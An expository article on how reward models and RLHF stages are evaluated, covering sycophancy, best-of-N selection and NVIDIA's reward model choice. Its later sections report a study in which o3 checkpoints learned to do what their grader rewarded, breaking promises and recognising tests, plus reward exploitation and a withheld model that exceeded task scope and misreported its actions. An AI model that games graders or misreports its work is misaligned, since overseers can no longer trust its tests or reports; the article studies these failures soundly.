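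Δ need not be positive even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they compare one agreeing answer with ten equally common corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, an especially good one, to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. They therefore choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these preferences exactly still gives the corrections an average score about 0.1 higher than the agreeing answer's, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement.

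Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts into which they had written a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The effect of optimization on overall sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as the reward model.

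Some reward models discourage agreement with the user. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), best-of-N selection with the reward model Starling-RM reduced sycophancy in feedback on poems. Starling-LM, the corresponding policy trained with RLHF, was still sycophantic, which testing the reward model alone would not have revealed. It gave more positive feedback on 70% of poems when the user liked them, but on only 7% when the user disliked them.

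Bhattacharjee and colleagues followed the effect of a biased reward through training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite, then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, the models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained toward their opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and by the end it was positive for all 20 values. When the researchers chose 20 values at random instead, the gaps went in both directions.

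Their tests also support OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Putting a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The users were invented, and the effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

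Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, offer the strongest evidence against treating preference training as the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Models trained only to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. In the OLMo 3 family, the largest increase on the opinion benchmark came later, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

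Preferences may still have had an indirect effect, because other preference-trained models wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues also studied small models and standard preference datasets, not a reward built from users' ratings of their own conversations. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a model can learn most of its sycophancy before preference training and still become noticeably more sycophantic when a developer changes the reward.

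### Later models on dedicated tests

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI later scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

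These are large improvements, and the A/B tests now included a measurement that did not depend on users' approval. But training and the tests could share a different bias if the same grader scored both, or if their graders missed the same problems. OpenAI doesn't say how different the graders were.

User appeal and low sycophancy continued to conflict after GPT-5's release in August 2025, and some users found the model cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

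A good average can also hide weak areas. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a 2026 Anthropic study that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people asked for guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

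## How laboratories choose which stage to measure

Developers can run a user trial like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update only once they have a finished model. They make most of their choices earlier, when they have only labels or a few candidate reward models, and laboratories have described quite different ways of making those choices.

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, an early family of open chat models, called reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final model's performance. It argued that, all else being equal, a better reward model would lead directly to a better chat model. Meta focused on the reward model partly because researchers had no agreed way to evaluate a chat model thoroughly, but could easily check whether a reward model ranked a pair as the annotators did. Meta also compared versions of the policy by the scores its latest reward models gave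 them, which was cheaper and faster than asking people, and used human evaluations to check the major versions. Later results have weakened the argument, since reward models whose benchmark scores differ by almost 20 points can produce equally good policies.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used simple rules instead of a learned reward model when it trained DeepSeek-R1 (2025) on reasoning tasks. The rules checked whether the final answer was right and in the required format. DeepSeek said it avoided a learned reward model because a policy may learn to exploit one during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining one takes extra computing power and complicates the process. It still used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple rule can check.

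Another group at Meta checked a reward model against the behavior of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the reward model estimated how likely an answer was to receive a "love" reaction. Its estimates predicted well how users would react to new policies, and a policy trained partly on its scores received 28% more love reactions in a live test. These results are good evidence that the reward model measured users' love reactions as intended, but weaker evidence that the answers improved, because users can love a worse answer and the researchers found that the policy could exploit the reward.

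### NVIDIA's choice of a reward model

*Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's account of training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, explains in unusual detail how the company chose its reward model. The team trained candidates from different language models on about 82,000 preference pairs and compared them mainly by their RewardBench scores.

| Starting model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 91.98 |
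| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 14B | 93.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 93.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B | 95.15 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 94.08 |
| Qwen3, 14B, thinking mode | 46.38 |
| Qwen3, 14B, non-thinking mode | 91.72 |

WorldPM, a Qwen2.5 model that had already trained on 15 million preference pairs, did better early in training, but the ordinary 72B model caught up and slightly overtook it. The team chose the ordinary model.

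A benchmark can help identify poor reward models. In the table, the Qwen3 reward model in thinking mode scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and a few thousand scores were enough to show this. NVIDIA's team found that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poor policies, but the benchmark didn't always identify the best reward model, partly because reinforcement learning adds its own variation.

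The team trained an earlier 7B NVIDIA model with reward models from 7B to 72B to see how much the differences among the better candidates mattered. Training with the 72B reward model gave the best style-adjusted Arena Hard score, and a score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition about 3 points higher than training with the 7B reward model. Scores on programming tests differed by less than 1 point. The team suspects that RewardBench scores above about 90 reveal little about further differences between reward models, and that a reward model's weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers, matter more at that level.

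This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of the largest reward model. The team used the same training settings for all sizes, without a KL penalty, and those settings suited the 72B model. Smaller reward models gave noisier scores, and training with them needed more safeguards. In separate runs with the 7B reward model, the team changed how it averaged the loss and limited extreme rewards. Training then stayed stable for 950 steps instead of 350, and the best Arena Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72B reward model and a different policy, the score was 91.0 without such safeguards and 90.0 with them. A fair comparison would therefore require tuning the settings for each reward model, which multiplies the number of training runs.

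NVIDIA's final policies started from Qwen3 models, but its reward model started from Qwen2.5, because Qwen3 did worse on RewardBench at the same size. A Qwen3 reward model might still have trained these policies better, since Malik and colleagues got poor results when the reward model and policy came from different lines of training. RewardBench can't test this because it scores the reward model without involving the policy.

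### Copying the recipe and not the weights

Malik and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, conclude from their own PPO runs that a team should copy the data and training method of a reward model at the top of a leaderboard rather than use the model itself. The team would train a new reward model from its own policy or a closely related model, on prompts like those it will use in reinforcement learning. They consider a good accuracy score necessary but not sufficient for good results from reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, they consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to picking a finished reward model.

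Some parts of a reward model's training recipe carry over to a new starting model better than others. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, adding one dataset to another raised the average benchmark score for every starting model they tried. Training for two passes through the data instead of the usual one helped in some cases, and eight of their 18 best reward models used two passes. Skill at mathematics depended much more on the starting model. Reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored higher on the mathematics questions than even 70-billion-parameter ones built from Llama and Tulu models. A team that copies the recipe of a reward model with a high mathematics score, but starts from a model that is weak at mathematics, may therefore lose that advantage.

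The advice also makes the published score less useful. A team that retrains the reward model from a different starting point must measure the new model's accuracy again, and it still doesn't know how good a policy the new model will train.

### Cost, delay and finding the fault

| Measurement | Main extra cost | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator agreement | A second label on a sample of comparisons | Unclear instructions and careless annotators, but not mistakes that annotators share |
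| Reward model accuracy | Scoring a few thousand test answers | Bad labels or a badly trained reward model, without telling them apart |
| Best-of-N | Sampling answers once and scoring them with each candidate | Reward model errors on answers the policy already writes |
| Tests of the trained policy | A training run for each candidate | Faults from any stage, if the tests cover them |
| Trials with users | A trained policy and time to collect reactions | Faults that users notice and dislike |

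NVIDIA's settings show roughly how much more compute it takes to train a policy than to test a reward model. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight answers to each, and training took about 800 steps, so the policy wrote roughly 820,000 answers of up to 12,000 tokens, and the 72B reward model had to score them all. Testing a reward model on RewardBench takes about 6,000 scores, two for each of its roughly 3,000 comparisons. One policy training run therefore needs over 130 times as many scores, plus the compute to write the answers and update the policy. Training the reward model takes much less compute than training the policy, since one pass through 82,000 pairs means reading 164,000 answers that already exist.

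Comparing many candidate reward models with best-of-N takes little compute because they can all score the same answers, as Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models did. But policy training requires generating separate answers for each candidate.

Measuring a later stage also takes longer. The team trained nine policies, then took a week to collect Arena votes on them. If the votes had revealed a problem with the labels, the team would have had to collect new labels, retrain the reward models, and then repeat the policy training and the voting.

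The main drawback of testing only the finished model is that a bad result doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a team makes five changes to its training and the new model is worse. Retraining without each change in turn takes five more runs, and testing every combination would take 32 in all. If the team tests the labels and the reward model first, it can rule out some causes before starting any of these runs.

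NVIDIA's team reduced this problem by training in stages and testing the policy after each one. The stages were, in order, human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair. The table shows stage-by-stage results for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without visible reasoning. IFEval tests whether an answer obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

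| Stage | IFEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 70.8 | 70.0 |
| After training on the reward model | 50.1 | 90.1 |
| After all stages | 90.2 | 87.9 |

Training with the reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 20 points but lowered the IFEval score by almost 21, a drop that could not be foreseen from the reward model's score of 95.15 on RewardBench. The team attributes the drop mainly to the similarity between the training prompts and those in IFEval, and adds that the qualities people generally prefer can conflict with following instructions strictly. Testing only the finished model would have produced a score of 90.2 and missed the drop.

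Knowing where the loss occurred let the team repair it in the next stage, though the first attempt caused a different fault. A program that rewarded answers only for obeying the instructions made the model worse by the standards of Arena Hard, since a badly written summary can still be under 300 words. For the model with a choice of modes, the team solved this by training instruction following only in the mode without visible reasoning. For the models that always reason, it combined the two rewards:

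$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat r_{\text{RM}}) & \text{if the answer obeys the instructions} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's score after the same rescaling as in GRPO, and σ is the logistic function. An answer that breaks an instruction gets no reward, whatever its score. Answers that follow the instructions get up to one extra point, with higher-scoring answers getting more.

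The same team also chose a reward by comparing trained policies. For software repair, it rewarded one policy for matching the wording of a human fix and another based on a language model's judgment of whether the policy's fix did the same thing as the human one. Working from files picked out by a search, the first policy solved 41.6% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 42.3%. The starting model had solved 38.8%. The two policies differed by only three or four problems, so even a direct comparison of policies can fail to show clearly which reward is better.

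### Choosing among 13 reward models

How much a team gains by training more than one policy depends on how well its benchmark predicts the result. Suppose it has 13 finished reward models, the number in Shang and colleagues' main comparison. Let m be a reward model's benchmark score and q the quality of the policy it would produce, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

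$$q = \rho\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where ε is a standard normal variable that is independent of m and covers everything the benchmark misses. The highest of 13 independent standard normal values is 1.67 on average, so picking the top scorer gives an expected quality of 1.67ρ.

Training policies with the top three and keeping the best adds a second chance to find a good one. The top three benchmark scores average 1.23, and the highest of three independent values of ε averages 0.85. If the team picked the candidate with the highest ε, its expected quality would be

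$$1.23\,\rho + 0.85\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

which is 1.27 when ρ is 0.4. Picking the policy that is actually best can only do better, so this is a minimum.

| Method | Training runs | Expected quality, ρ = 0.4 | Expected quality, ρ = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top scorer | 1 | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Train with three at random, keep the best | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Train with the top three, keep the best | 3 | at least 1.27 | at least 1.48 |
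| Train with all 13, keep the best | 13 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

If the policies' win rates had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, choosing the top-scoring candidate at ρ = 0.4 would gain 2.7 points over an average candidate, and training with the top three would gain at least 5.1. Also training with the other ten would add at most 1.6 points more.

Malik and colleagues found the correlation of 0.87 under best-of-N. With a benchmark that good, extra training runs add little. Training with all 13 candidates and keeping the best result gains only 0.22 standard deviations over training with the top scorer alone. But the candidates on a laboratory's final list usually differ much less, and this range restriction could lower the correlation to about 0.4. Training with three candidates picked at random and keeping the best result would then do better, on average, than training with the top scorer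 alone. This holds whenever the correlation is below about 0.51.

The calculation assumes that the team measures policy quality without error. In practice, a second training run with the same reward model can give a different policy, and tests have their own sampling error. If these errors vary as much as the real differences between candidates, the guaranteed quality from the top three at ρ = 0.4 drops from 1.27 to about 1.0, which is still better than 0.67. The figure of 1.0 assumes that the team weights the benchmark scores and the measured results sensibly.

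Real results are also not normally distributed, because some reward models severely damage the policy. If one of the 13 would do this and the benchmark doesn't show which, a team that trains only one policy has an 8% chance of choosing that reward model. A team that trains three policies with different reward models and tests them will avoid the damaged policy unless its tests miss the damage.

Using shorter runs or a smaller policy for the trial saves compute but can favor the wrong reward model. In the mathematics experiments, one checker looked sound for hundreds of steps before the policy learned to exploit it, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model can change with the starting policy. NVIDIA's comparison of four sizes used an older 7-billion-parameter model, so its results may not hold for other starting policies.

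### A policy that follows the grader

Overoptimization is one reason to avoid comparing the resulting policies by their training reward. Another is evidence that training can teach a model to look for what its grader rewards, even when that differs from what its developers want. The grader is whatever process scores the model's answers, including a reward model.

A model that does what it expects the grader to reward is hard to distinguish from one that does what developers want, because they behave identically unless these aims conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents about its grader. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership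 preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers put the information in training documents because a capable model might not believe a strange claim in its prompt, or might recognize the claim as a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in one reinforcement learning run. That run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3.

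| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. Højmark and colleagues also averaged results over 14 programming tests in which the grader and another party, such as users, preferred different coding styles. The model chose the grader's preferred style more often as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training.

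The right-hand column suggests how an ordinary test could mislead. If a model assumes that an honesty test rewards honesty, the late version would look more honest than the early one, breaking 9% of promises instead of 24%. This reading is tentative because the documents themselves seem to have made both versions think more about honesty. Before being trained on the documents, the early version broke the promise much more often than either of its copies did afterwards.

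Researchers can't use a rising training reward to tell the two kinds of model apart. A separate test also fails if the model correctly guesses what that test rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that high scores on alignment tests may then be weak evidence of how a model behaves where oversight is weak or absent. Their own method is also vulnerable, since in some transcripts a model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preference because it expected that choice to score well.

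### OpenAI's tests of the model itself

OpenAI now requires a trained model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use it. The company's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls this evaluation "blocking" and also describes monitoring of everything the model does during a task, including its written reasoning. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI confines models to isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them.

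In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned release because of such tests. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within the authorized scope of a task and one about reporting the actions it had taken.

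A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers would poorly predict either fault, because both concern what a model does over a long task, and whether its final report is honest depends on actions that the report may leave out. OpenAI found the faults only after the model was finished, and couldn't release it. The decision not to release it also shows a change in priorities since the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released because of good results from users, despite testers' doubts.

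Tests before internal use can miss faults too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways that none of the existing tests had captured, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring that follows a whole task, then restored limited access. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". With the new tests, OpenAI can catch these failures in later models before anyone uses them, and retrain the model rather than deal with an incident.
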